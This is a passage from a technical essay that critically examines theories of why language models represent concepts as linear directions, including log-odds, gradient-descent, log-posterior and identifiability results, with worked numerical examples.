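The set-up probably favors linearity. It used probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, which give log-odds between −0.85 and 0.85, so any dependence between the concepts was fairly weak. The gap in the example with the long-reigning queen is 2.20, larger than any of these graphs could produce.

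The number of dimensions matters more. In that example the model stored the interaction between gender and royalty in a third coordinate. A simulated model with seven concepts has only seven dimensions for 128 tokens, so it can't give every interaction its own coordinate. With 128 dimensions, each token could have its own axis, and the model could match any table of probabilities arbitrarily closely even with every gender difference at right angles to every other. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, but the runs they describe only reduce it, and the alignment weakens slightly. Runs with more dimensions than concepts would be more informative.

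LLaMA-2 also has fewer dimensions (4,096) than tokens (32,000), so the choice isn't unreasonable. But it means that some of the alignment in the simulations may come from the shortage of dimensions.

### Why the vectors line up anyway

Jiang and colleagues attribute the alignment to gradient descent. In a context that fixes gender as female, every male token should have probability zero. The softmax can't produce a zero, so training keeps increasing the dot products that separate female tokens from male ones, and these eventually outweigh whatever is required to fit the finite log-odds. They prove this for a small part of the training problem, with two contexts, one fixing the concept at 1 and one at 0. If gradient descent adjusts only the token vectors, the cosine between any two of the concept's token differences tends to 1. If it also adjusts the context vectors, starting from vectors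 of equal length at right angles, the token differences also align with the difference between the two context vectors.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, reaches a similar result without hidden concepts. A context such as "She is excellent at her role as a" may be followed by "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" in the training text, but never by "run". Thrampoulidis keeps the context vectors fixed and trains the unembedding vectors by gradient descent. When the data can be fitted perfectly, the solution has a finite part, which gives the correct log-odds between tokens that do occur, and a part that grows without limit in the direction that best separates those tokens from the ones that never occur. Theorem 3 is about the finite part. Its projection discards most of the growing part, which makes up most of each vector after long training.

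*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the context vectors free, as in Jiang and colleagues' lookup tables. The growing part of the logits then depends only on which tokens can follow each context, not on how often they do. In the four-token language, the context "royal" allows "king" and "queen" whether P(female) among royals is 0.9 or 0.5, so the growing part should be the same for the independent table and the dependent one. This would help explain why random graphs with different probabilities all gave nearly the same cosines, but the analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, and the simulations had far fewer. The analysis also doesn't show that the growing part has parallel differences.

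Zhao and colleagues checked their predictions on a small four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. Contexts that allowed the same next tokens ended up with closely aligned vectors, so the effect is not limited to lookup tables. But a large language model doesn't come close to the lowest possible loss on its training text, where most long contexts occur only once. It is also unclear whether ordinary text contains many next tokens with a probability of exactly zero. The word "king" is unlikely after "She is the", but it could appear there in a story about a girl in a school play. If it appears once in a million times, the correct log-odds are about −14, which is large in magnitude but finite, so the growth eventually stops.

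Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) note in *How are linear representations learned?* that Jiang and colleagues prove perfect alignment only in the limit of endless training. In practice, the cosine can rise and fall during training and often stays well below 1. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, it levelled off well below 1 in an image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes.

To explain this, Yang and colleagues solve the training of a small linear network exactly. The data have two yes-or-no concepts, shape and color, and the question is whether the difference between a square and a circle points the same way for red objects as for blue ones. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and color, divided by the strength of shape alone. It has one value for the network's inputs, ν_x, and another for its targets, ν_y. At the end of training the cosine is

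(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the cosine is 1. If ν is 0.25 for both, it is 0.6. The two concepts are independent here, because all four combinations of shape and color are equally common. The interaction in the inputs and the targets permanently limits the alignment. Jiang and colleagues' reduced problem has no such limit, and the cosine tends to 1. Yang and colleagues' network also minimises squared error, while a language model uses cross-entropy, which produces the push towards zero probabilities in Jiang and colleagues' argument. That mechanism is therefore more relevant in principle, but only measurements can show whether training lasts long enough for it to dominate.

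### Context and token directions in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues looked for such alignment in LLaMA-2. They tested one prediction from gradient descent, that the context difference for a concept should point the same way as the token difference. They did not test the log-odds condition, and it's not clear how one could, since nobody has a list of the concepts behind English or of the values that a given text fixes.

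For languages, Jiang and colleagues took pairs of translated sentences from a collection of books and averaged the differences between their context vectors. They compared this average with the average token differences for the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. The French–Spanish context difference was most similar to token differences between languages, including the matching one, and the other three language pairs gave similar results. The comparison used the absolute value of the cosine, so a context difference pointing in the opposite direction to the token difference would also have counted as a match.

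They also used the Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy" instead of "weak". They measured the cosine between the difference in contexts and the difference in the words that distinguish them. The average cosine was 0.042 and the highest was 0.161 when the contexts and words came from the same pair, compared with an average of 0.011 and a high of 0.081 when they came from different pairs.

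So matching pairs are more alike than the others, as the theory predicts. But a cosine of 0.042 means one vector's direction accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the other's squared length, compared with over 90 per cent in the basic simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of language, and add that abstract concepts may not lie along a single dimension. They still consider the partial alignment strong support for their theory, which seems too generous. Many theories would predict that the vector for a context favoring "heavy" over "weak" has a slightly positive dot product with the difference between those words' vectors. By the log-odds identity, this will be true of any softmax model that has learned to prefer the right word.

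Jiang and colleagues compared the Winograd contexts with the 27 concepts, and the largest similarities they report are around 0.3. Contexts ending in "too wide" and "too narrow" matched the small-to-big direction at 0.309. The best match, at 0.311, was between the male-to-female direction and a pair of sentences about Anne, who has given birth to a daughter. One sentence then describes a charming woman and the other a charming baby. They find this match reasonable because woman, baby, male and female are all attributes of a person. But the baby is a daughter, so the two sentences don't differ in gender. These are also the highest values from many comparisons, some of which would look meaningful by chance.

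## When the next word reveals a concept only in part

Jiang and colleagues' model gives every combination of concept values its own token, so the next word reveals every concept. Most words reveal much less. Suppose that 90 per cent of the women at a wedding wear a dress and the rest wear a suit, while the proportions are reversed for the men. If the next word after "The guest arrived in a" is "dress", the guest is probably a woman but could be a man.

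To predict the next word y after a text x, a model has to average over the possible combinations c of concept values:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

Here p(c|x) is the posterior probability of the combination c given the text. The softmax makes the log-odds of two tokens linear in f(x). But the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so these log-odds need not be linear in log p(c|x). In the wedding example, gender is the only concept.

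| Probability of a woman, given the text | Log-odds of a woman | Probability of "dress" | Log-odds of "dress" against "suit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.820 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.899 | 2.19 |

The last column cannot exceed 2.20, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, however clear the text is about the guest. If clothes matched gender perfectly, the last column would equal the second.

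This limits how far word pairs can share a direction. Suppose "woman" and "man" match gender perfectly, so that their log-odds follow the second column. The ratio of the last column to the second falls from 0.69 to 0.32, so the two log-odds aren't proportional. By Marconato and colleagues' lemma, a model that gets these odds right can't have parallel differences for "dress"–"suit" and "woman"–"man", even though gender is the only concept involved. The direction for "dress" against "suit" still ranks texts correctly by how likely a woman is, but it doesn't measure the log-odds of a woman.

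### The log-posterior theorem

*I Predict Therefore I Am* argues that f(x) is nevertheless approximately linear in the log-posterior, the list of log p(c|x) for all combinations c. Its model is much closer to language than one with a token for every combination. In its model, concepts can have any number of values and depend on one another in any way, several combinations can produce the same token, and a text can make a concept value more or less likely without determining it.

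The next token must still be independent of the text once we know c. So c has to include everything in the text that helps predict the next word, such as the name of a character who last appeared three pages ago. Many of the variables in c would not be concepts in the ordinary sense.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives p(c|x,y) = p(y|c) p(c|x) / p(y|x). Taking logarithms and rearranging, we get

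log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x,y)

The left side doesn't depend on c, so it also equals any weighted average of the right side over the combinations. The weights used here are p(c|y), the probability of each combination given the token alone. With the softmax formula on the left, this becomes

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = Σ p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b(y) − h(x,y)

where b(y) is the average of log p(y|c), which depends only on the token, and h(x,y) is the average of log p(c|x,y), which depends on the text as well. Subtracting the equation for y0 from the one for y1 removes Z(x):

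f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0)) = Σ [p(c|y1) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x) − [h(x,y1) − h(x,y0)] + constant

The sum on the right is the main term, which is linear in the log-posterior and has the same coefficients for every text. The difference between the two values of h is the remainder, which changes with the text and need not be linear in the log-posterior. So far the equation is exact whenever all the probabilities are positive, and it does not restrict how the model represents anything. The theorem's substantive claim is that the remainder is negligible.

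With enough token pairs, we can solve these equations for f(x):

f(x) = A [log p(c|x) for every c] + b − (remainder)

The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text.

### The four conditions

The diversity condition ensures that the equations have a solution. If there are ℓ combinations, the theorem requires ℓ token pairs whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, which is possible only with at least ℓ dimensions. LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would be enough for 12 yes-or-no concepts.

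The theorem also requires the ℓ lists of differences p(c|y1) − p(c|y0), one for each pair, to be linearly independent. This is impossible because each list is the difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero, and at most ℓ − 1 such lists can be independent. This matters little for recovering the posterior, because probabilities sum to one and we need to know their logarithms only up to a shared constant. But the linear map A can't be invertible, contrary to the abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am*.

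*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, keeps only the condition on the unembedding vectors and allows more combinations than dimensions. This is more realistic, but f(x) then determines the log-posterior only under further assumptions.

The other three conditions are meant to remove the remainder. Approximate invertibility requires the text and the next token together to make one combination almost certain, so that the probability ε of all the others tends to zero. The total-variation condition concerns two tokens' distributions over combinations, p(c|y1) and p(c|y0). Their total-variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. It must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. The coverage condition, which appears only in the proof, requires log p(c|x,y1)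 and log p(c|x,y0) to differ by less than a small number δ for every c. Together these give an approximate bound on the size of the remainder:

2 × TV × |log ε| + δ

### When nothing is uncertain

According to the theorem, the relation is exact when ε is zero. One combination c* then has probability 1 given the text and the token, and the proof concludes that h is zero because log 1 is zero. But h averages over p(c|y), which can also give weight to the other combinations. Those have probability 0 given the text and the token, so the logarithms of their probabilities are minus infinity.

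In the wedding example, suppose the text makes clear that the guest is a woman, and that half of all guests are women. The probability of a man is then 0 given the text and "dress", but still 0.1 given "dress" alone, so h is minus infinity. The main term is also infinite, because p(c|x) is 0 for a man. The formula therefore subtracts one infinite quantity from another, although the log-odds it should give are 2.20.

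The relation is exact when each token reveals the whole combination, as in the wedding with perfect matching. The average in h then has a single term, the logarithm of 1. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' model, this case allows synonyms, since several tokens can reveal the same combination. But two tokens that reveal different combinations have a total-variation distance of 1, the largest possible, while the approximate version of the theorem requires this distance to tend to zero.

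### The main term shrinks as well

We can calculate both terms for the wedding, again with equal numbers of men and women. The constants cancel, and the main term is TV times the log-odds of a woman. TV is 0.8 if 90 per cent of guests wear clothes typical of their sex, and 0.01 if only 50.5 per cent do. The smaller value is closer to what the conditions require.

| Matching | Probability of a woman, given the text | Main term | Remainder | Token log-odds (main term minus remainder) |
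|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.241 | 1.516 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 3.676 | 1.565 | 2.111 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 5.525 | 3.337 | 2.188 |
| 50.5% | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 50.5% | 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 50.5% | 0.999 | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

In the upper half, the remainder grows as the text becomes clearer. The word "dress" reveals a fixed amount about gender in these weddings, so TV stays at 0.8 while |log ε| increases. In the lower half, the remainder is as small as everything else, but it rises from 27 to 71 per cent of the main term. A model could compensate for such small log-odds by making the unembedding differences short, which would let f(x) vary by a normal amount. But solving for f(x) would then divide the remainder by the same short lengths.

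The coverage condition shows that this is not a quirk of the example. By Bayes' rule, the difference that must stay below δ is

log [p(y1|c)/p(y0|c)] − log [p(y1|x)/p(y0|x)]

If this is small for every c, all combinations give nearly the same odds of y1 against y0. The odds in any text are an average of the odds for these combinations, so the log-odds in two texts can differ by at most 2δ. As δ tends to zero, so does the effect of the text on the choice between the two tokens.

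Liu and colleagues prove a lemma that, under their version of the total-variation condition, the main term tends to zero as the text comes to determine the concepts. They cite this lemma as a reason to drop the remainder, but the lemma is about log p(c|x) and the remainder contains log p(c|x,y). If we accept the lemma as stated, their theorem reduces to f(x) ≈ b, where b is the same vector for every text.

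The log-posterior could still be a useful approximation where these conditions fail. The remainder is only 14 per cent of the main term in the first row of the table, and it would be about 2 per cent for a text that makes a woman 70 per cent likely. So the approximation works best when tokens are informative and the text is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of what the theorem assumes.

### From combinations to single concepts

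Even if the main term does describe f(x), the theorem still concerns whole combinations of concepts, such as "royal, female and French". To get the probability of "female", we have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it, which puts a sum inside the logarithm again. Liu and colleagues themselves make this objection to the earlier theorem.

The difficulty disappears if the posterior is a product of separate probabilities, one for each concept. Its logarithm is then a sum, and A maps each term to a separate contribution to f(x). Because the coefficients in the main term sum to zero, a yes-or-no concept contributes a fixed vector times its log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), and so has a single direction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* gets the same result by assuming that two texts differing in one concept are equally clear about it, but the assumption is unnecessary.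 A concept with three values, such as French, Spanish and German, can take up two dimensions.

Both papers derive the product form from certainty about the concepts. As the text comes to determine all of them, the KL divergence between the posterior and the product tends to zero. But the KL divergence weights each combination of concepts by its probability, so errors in unlikely combinations barely affect it. The main term, however, includes the logarithm for every combination, with weights that don't depend on the text.

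Suppose a text gives "royal and female" a probability of 0.98, "common and male" 0.01, and the other two combinations 0.005 each. "Common" and "male" then each have a probability of 0.015. Their product is 0.000225, but the true probability of the combination is 44 times as large, an error of 3.8 in the logarithm. Making all three unlikely combinations a hundred times less likely reduces the KL divergence from 0.037 to 0.0008 but increases the error in the logarithm to 8.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is accurate for the high-probability combinations.

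Another assumption would give one direction per concept without requiring certainty. Suppose the text provides separate evidence about each concept, so that p(x|c) is a product with one factor per concept. Then

log p(c|x) = log p(c) + (one term for each concept) − log p(x)

The first part can contain any dependence between the concepts, but it is the same for every text, so A turns it into a constant vector. The last part is the same for every combination and drops out. This leaves a direction for each concept, and a text's position along that direction measures the strength of the evidence. The result applies to differences between context vectors in the example of the long-reigning queen, but the token differences there still can't be parallel. The assumption fails when evidence bears on a combination of concepts, as in a text whose narrator is either a king or a maid. Like Korchinski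 and colleagues' assumption of independent attributes, it is an assumption about language and doesn't follow from the softmax.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* also interprets steering as changing the posterior of a concept. This can't be right in general when words reveal concepts only in part. No belief about the guest's gender can raise the log-odds of "dress" above 2.20, but adding a large enough vector to f(x) can raise them as high as we like.

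### The simulations

*I Predict Therefore I Am* simulates three to eight yes-or-no concepts connected by random graphs, where the probability of each concept given its parents lies between 0.2 and 0.8. It encodes each combination of concept values as a string of binary variables, hides one variable, and trains a three-layer network to predict it from the others. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, to predict the concepts from the network's last internal vector.

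The probe became more accurate as the network received more of the observed variables, and it stayed accurate across different graphs and numbers of concepts. This fits the theorem, but we would expect the improvement under almost any theory, because extra variables carry extra information about the concepts. High classification accuracy also doesn't show that the network's vectors are linear in the log-posterior, since a probe can classify well whenever the vectors for a concept's two values lie on opposite sides of a boundary. A much sharper test would be to calculate the true posterior and compare it with the vectors directly, which would be easy with three concepts because they have only eight combinations.

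### The tests on Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek

There is no list of the true concepts behind real text, so the experiments on language models can only test what the theory implies about linear probes. They use Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, each a set of word pairs, and take the individual words as input texts. For each concept, the experimenters averaged the differences between the pairs' final context vectors and trained a linear probe to tell the two sides apart. They scaled all the vectors to length 1, so the dot product of a difference and a probe is their cosine. Comparing every difference with every probe gives a 27 by 27 table of cosines. According to the paper, this table should be close to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

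The tables looked roughly like this for LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, Pythia models (a family of open research models) with up to 12 billion, LLaMA-3, and DeepSeek-R1. The pattern also held for eight more sets of pairs, including positive versus negative words and true versus false.

The theory doesn't quite predict the identity matrix. A probe for one concept should not respond to the others, so it must be at right angles to their directions, but it need not point along its own concept's direction. If two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the probe that measures the first and does not respond to the second points along (1, −0.75), and its cosine with the first direction is 0.8. The 27 concepts also overlap, because several contrast the same verb forms or the same languages. If their directions fit the theory exactly, they would span at most 23 dimensions,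 but a 27-by-27 identity matrix requires 27.

A table close to the identity would be likely even if the theory were false. When logistic regression starts from zero with equal numbers of words on each side, its weights first move along the difference between the two sides' averages. They tend to stay fairly close to that direction when there are far more dimensions than words and the training penalises large weights, so the method itself partly produces the high cosines on the diagonal. Cosines off the diagonal would be near zero because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

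The appendix to *I Predict Therefore I Am* addresses part of this problem. It computes the average difference from half of the pairs, trains the probe on the other half, and repeats the procedure with shuffled labels as a baseline. The diagonal stood out with separate halves but not with shuffled labels. This rules out the simplest artefact and shows that different pairs for the same concept share a direction. But all these theories try to explain that shared direction, so the result doesn't favor log-posteriors over the alternatives. A more specific test would vary the strength of the evidence for a concept and check whether the probe's reading rises in proportion to the log-odds or levels off, as it does in the wedding example.

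### Measuring the remainder

Another check uses the accuracy of linear probes on held-out pairs as a proxy for the size of the remainder, on the grounds that a large remainder would make probes fail. Accuracy was high for most concepts in five Pythia models. But a probe can be highly accurate even when the remainder is large. In the wedding example with 90 per cent matching, the sign of the token log-odds identifies the more likely gender in every text, even when the remainder is larger than the log-odds themselves.

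The other check is an attempt to estimate TV and ε. It rescales the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to one and treats the result as a posterior. This turns 27 separate concepts into mutually exclusive alternatives, although a word can be both French and plural. The distances from a reference concept ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. The estimate of ε was 0.7473, which was the 5 per cent quantile, so about 95 per cent of inputs had a higher value.

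The appendix multiplies each distance by |log ε|, which is 0.29 for its ε of 0.7473, and concludes that the remainder is negligible because every product is below 0.09. But the products are small because ε is large. With an ε of 0.001, the largest would be about 2. Approximate invertibility requires ε to be close to 0, and here the most likely alternative usually had a probability of only about 25 per cent or less, so by this measure the condition fails.

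### Sparse autoencoders

The theorem can also help evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of features, using only a few for each vector. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, but they usually have no independent measure of the concept to compare it with. *I Predict Therefore I Am* proposes using a linear probe's output as this measure, and scores an autoencoder by how well its best-matching feature for each concept correlates with the probe's output.

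The paper compares three existing designs with a new one. The new design adds features, and a second penalty encourages them to vary together, as related concepts might. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, its average correlation was 0.771, against 0.762 for the best of the others, but this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The lead was clearer on some individual concepts, such as the relation between a thing and its part, where the score rose from 0.457 to 0.506.

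The highest score, 0.995, was for the four pairs of possessive pronouns, which are only eight words. Even if all 32,768 features in each autoencoder were unrelated to the concept and roughly normally distributed, the best of them would typically reach a correlation of about 0.97 on that many words. Choosing the best feature also inflates the scores for the larger sets, though by much less.

Liu and colleagues use their version of the theorem to design a different kind of autoencoder. Its features are meant to be log-posteriors, so they can be negative, and the sparsity penalty applies to an approximation of their exponentials. On Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, its features correlated with the probes at roughly 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for standard designs.

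This is an improvement on the chosen measure, but it isn't clear that the theorem explains it. The theorem lists one log-posterior for every value of every concept. If the features matched this list, their exponentials would always add up to the number of concepts, so a penalty on that sum would be the same for every text and couldn't favor sparse solutions. The correlations hardly changed when Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. They also trained classifiers on the features for 113 other tasks, using between 4 and 128 examples each. The new features often did better than those of standard autoencoders, but not by a statistically significant margin. On eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, the new features did better in nearly every case.

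## Whether models with the same predictions share the same directions

Researchers have found similar concept directions in Pythia, LLaMA and Gemma, although different groups trained these models from different random starting weights. The models also make similar predictions. Two models are distribution-equivalent if they give every token the same probability after every text. If a concept is linear in one of them, must it also be linear in the other? Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, meaning how far a model's observable behaviour determines its internal quantities.

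### Changes that leave every probability alone

Take any invertible matrix M. Replace each final context vector f(x) with Mf(x), and each unembedding vector g(y) with M⁻ᵀg(y), where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The new logit is

(Mf)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = fᵀg

so no probability changes. Doubling a coordinate in the context vectors and halving it in the unembedding vectors, as in the earlier example about units, is a special case. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also changes nothing, as noted earlier.

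For example, let M add the second coordinate of each context vector to its first. M⁻ᵀ then subtracts the first coordinate of each unembedding vector from its second. In the toy model, f(x) changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The unembedding vector for "king" changes from (2, 1) to (2, −1), "queen" from (2, −1) to (2, −3) and "tractor" from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1). The logits are still 5, 3 and −2.

M keeps parallel differences parallel, but it can change lengths and angles. The perpendicular unembedding differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. The directions in two equivalent models therefore need not have the same coordinates. At most, we can expect a single matrix that converts all of one model's vectors into the other's.

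### Why equal predictions imply a translation

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that such a matrix exists under a diversity condition. In Marconato and colleagues' version of the condition, a model's final context vectors and its unembedding differences must each span the whole space.

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two equivalent models with d dimensions each, the first of which meets the condition. Their log-odds agree, so for a fixed token y0 and any other token y

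f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0))

Choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a square matrix L. Put the second model's differences for the same tokens in L′. The d equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and since L is invertible,

f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x) = Mf′(x)

M is built only from unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text. It must be invertible, because the vectors f(x) = Mf′(x) span the space. Substituting Mf′(x) for f(x) in the first equation gives the corresponding rule for tokens, g(y) − g(y0) = M⁻ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y0)). So the changes described above are the only ones that keep the predictions the same.

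We can use M to translate any concept direction from the first model to the second. A probe w becomes Mᵀw and gives the same reading for every text. A steering vector v becomes M⁻¹v and has the same effect on the output.

Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild, because randomly chosen vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. The condition requires at least d + 1 tokens, and language models have many more. It fails, for example, in a model whose final normalisation subtracts the mean but adds no learned shift. Every f(x) is then orthogonal to one fixed vector, so the context vectors span only d − 1 dimensions.

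Roeder and colleagues measured how close trained models come to this ideal using canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear transform of the other and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation between networks trained separately on patches of small images rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

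They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. Vectors from the last layer were much more correlated across the four models than those from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. But the four models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, and the models don't make the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

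### Models of different sizes

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They keep only the part of each vector that affects predictions. For an unembedding difference, this part is its projection onto the subspace N from the lemma on parallel differences. For a context vector, it lies in a matching subspace of the same dimension. The dot product of these two parts equals the dot product of the full vectors.

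The dimension of these subspaces is the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank (the maximum number of linearly independent rows) of the table that lists the log-odds of every token against y0 for every text. Since the table contains only log-odds, effective complexity depends on the model's predictions and not on how the model stores them.

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and matched invertible linear maps relate their effective parts. *All or None* proves in Theorem 5 that models are extended-linearly equivalent exactly when they are distribution-equivalent. The proof is similar to the previous one, but uses pseudo-inverses where L may not be invertible and counts ranks to show that the two effective complexities are equal.

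The ineffective part can differ in any way between the models. In a vocabulary of "king" (2, 1), "queen" (2, −1) and "monarch" (2, 0), the first coordinate is the same for all three words, so the first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to every logit and cancels in the softmax. The second model in the table squares this coordinate of f(x).

| Text | f(x), first model | f(x), second model | Log-odds of "queen" against "king", both models |
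|---|---|---|---|
| "He is the" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 |
| "She is the" | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| "His title is" | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | −2 |
| "Her title is" | (3, −1) | (9, −1) | 2 |

In the first model, changing a text's gender moves its vector by (1, −2) in both pairs. In the second model, it moves the vector by (1, −2) in one pair and (5, −2) in the other, so the differences are not parallel. No matrix turns one model's vectors into the other's, because the first two vectors are the same in both models, and a matrix that leaves those two unchanged leaves every vector in the plane unchanged. The second coordinate still separates the texts by gender in both models. Marconato and colleagues give a similar example in which they add a cosine wave to the unused coordinate.

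### Linearity as a relation between texts

To say which linear properties equivalent models share, Marconato and colleagues define concepts by questions. Let s be a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and let q be a query that we append to it, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model is relationally linear for q if there is a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

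The equation only has to hold after projection onto a chosen subspace Γ, such as the line through g("yes") − g("no"). The idea goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton (2001).

Call that difference w. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then

f(s followed by q)·w = f(s)·(Aᵀw) + a·w

so Aᵀw is a concept direction for being in English. Its dot product with f(s), plus a constant, gives the log-odds of the answer before anyone has asked the question. The definition needs no hidden concepts and no counterfactual pairs of words.

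A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this equation. When the model processes the question, each layer's attention reads the earlier positions' vectors from before that layer's update, so it never reads f(s), the output after the last layer. And f(s) only needs to contain information that helps predict the next token. The language of the text helps, but the answer to "Did the writer own a dog?" usually doesn't, so f(s) may not contain it in any form.

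Theorem 14 is the result behind the title *All or None*. If one model is relationally linear for a query, every distribution-equivalent model is too, as long as the directions involved lie within the effective subspaces. When both models meet the diversity condition and the equation holds for whole vectors, the proof is a substitution. Replacing f with Mf′ and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

f′(s followed by q) = M⁻¹AM f′(s) + M⁻¹a

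which is the same property with a different matrix and vector. Linear probes for the answer carry over as well.

Theorem 15 makes the corresponding claim for parallel differences between unembedding vectors, but only within N. For word pairs, this follows from the lemma, because whether log-odds are proportional depends only on the predictions, which equivalent models share.

### What sharing leaves unexplained

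These theorems show that if a model has a linear property, its equivalents have it too, but they don't show that any model has the property. If a model with random weights has no gender direction, for example, neither do its equivalents. Marconato and colleagues describe their subject as the ubiquity of linear properties, and contrast it with Jiang and colleagues' work on the origins of these properties.

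The theorems are also about exact linearity, while real word pairs are only roughly parallel. In the earlier example with dependent concepts, stretching one coordinate reduced the cosine between two gender differences from 0.98 to 0 without changing any prediction. So models with the same predictions can have different cosines between raw vectors. Park and colleagues' test on LLaMA-2 avoids this problem, because cosines in their rescaled space are the same for all equivalent models that meet the diversity condition.

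Real models may be more regular than the theorems require. Researchers often plot vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and see parallel differences in the plots. Large distortions in the ineffective part would dominate such a plot and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions must be small in practice, perhaps because the models happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or because of the training algorithm or the architecture.

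### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their context vectors are far from any linear relation.

The earlier square of four words shows how. In the first model, "king" is at (−1, 1), "queen" at (1, 1), "man" at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). The second model swaps the positions of "queen" and "woman". Each of four texts should be followed by one of the words, and its context vector is at that word's corner. We then multiply all the unembedding vectors in both models by a number c.

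| c | Probability of the expected word, both models | KL divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0027 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 |

The difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman" in the first model but perpendicular to it in the second, whatever the value of c. There is also no matrix that maps the first model's context vectors to the second's, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite. The vector for the "king" text is opposite the one for the "woman" text in the first model, but opposite the one for the "queen" text in the second.

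The two models' predictions differ only for unlikely words. At c = 6, after the text where "king" is the expected next word, the first model makes "queen" about 163,000 times as likely as "woman", and the second does the reverse. All these probabilities are below one in 100,000, so the difference hardly affects the KL divergence. In the proof of exact identifiability, by contrast, the log-odds of two unlikely tokens matter as much as those of any other pair.

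Nielsen and colleagues computed the same effect for a similar construction. As they increased the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if each input in the data has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have unrelated vectors. Language model training data mostly meets this condition, since most long texts occur only once, but large models don't get near zero loss.

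The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In one run the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between the two models was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were far from equal. The experiment shows that models can perform almost equally well with different vectors, but not whether training produces models with different vectors and nearly equal predictions. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, since each class can have only two neighbours around the circle.

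On an artificial task, with widths from 16 to 256 units and twenty random starts for each, wider networks ended up with more similar predictions and more similar vectors. The distance between two models' predictions was measured by differences in log-probability, without giving likely tokens more weight. If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score for the models' d-dimensional vectors is at most 2dε. This bound is useful only when it is below 1, so for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions ε would have to be below about 0.0001.

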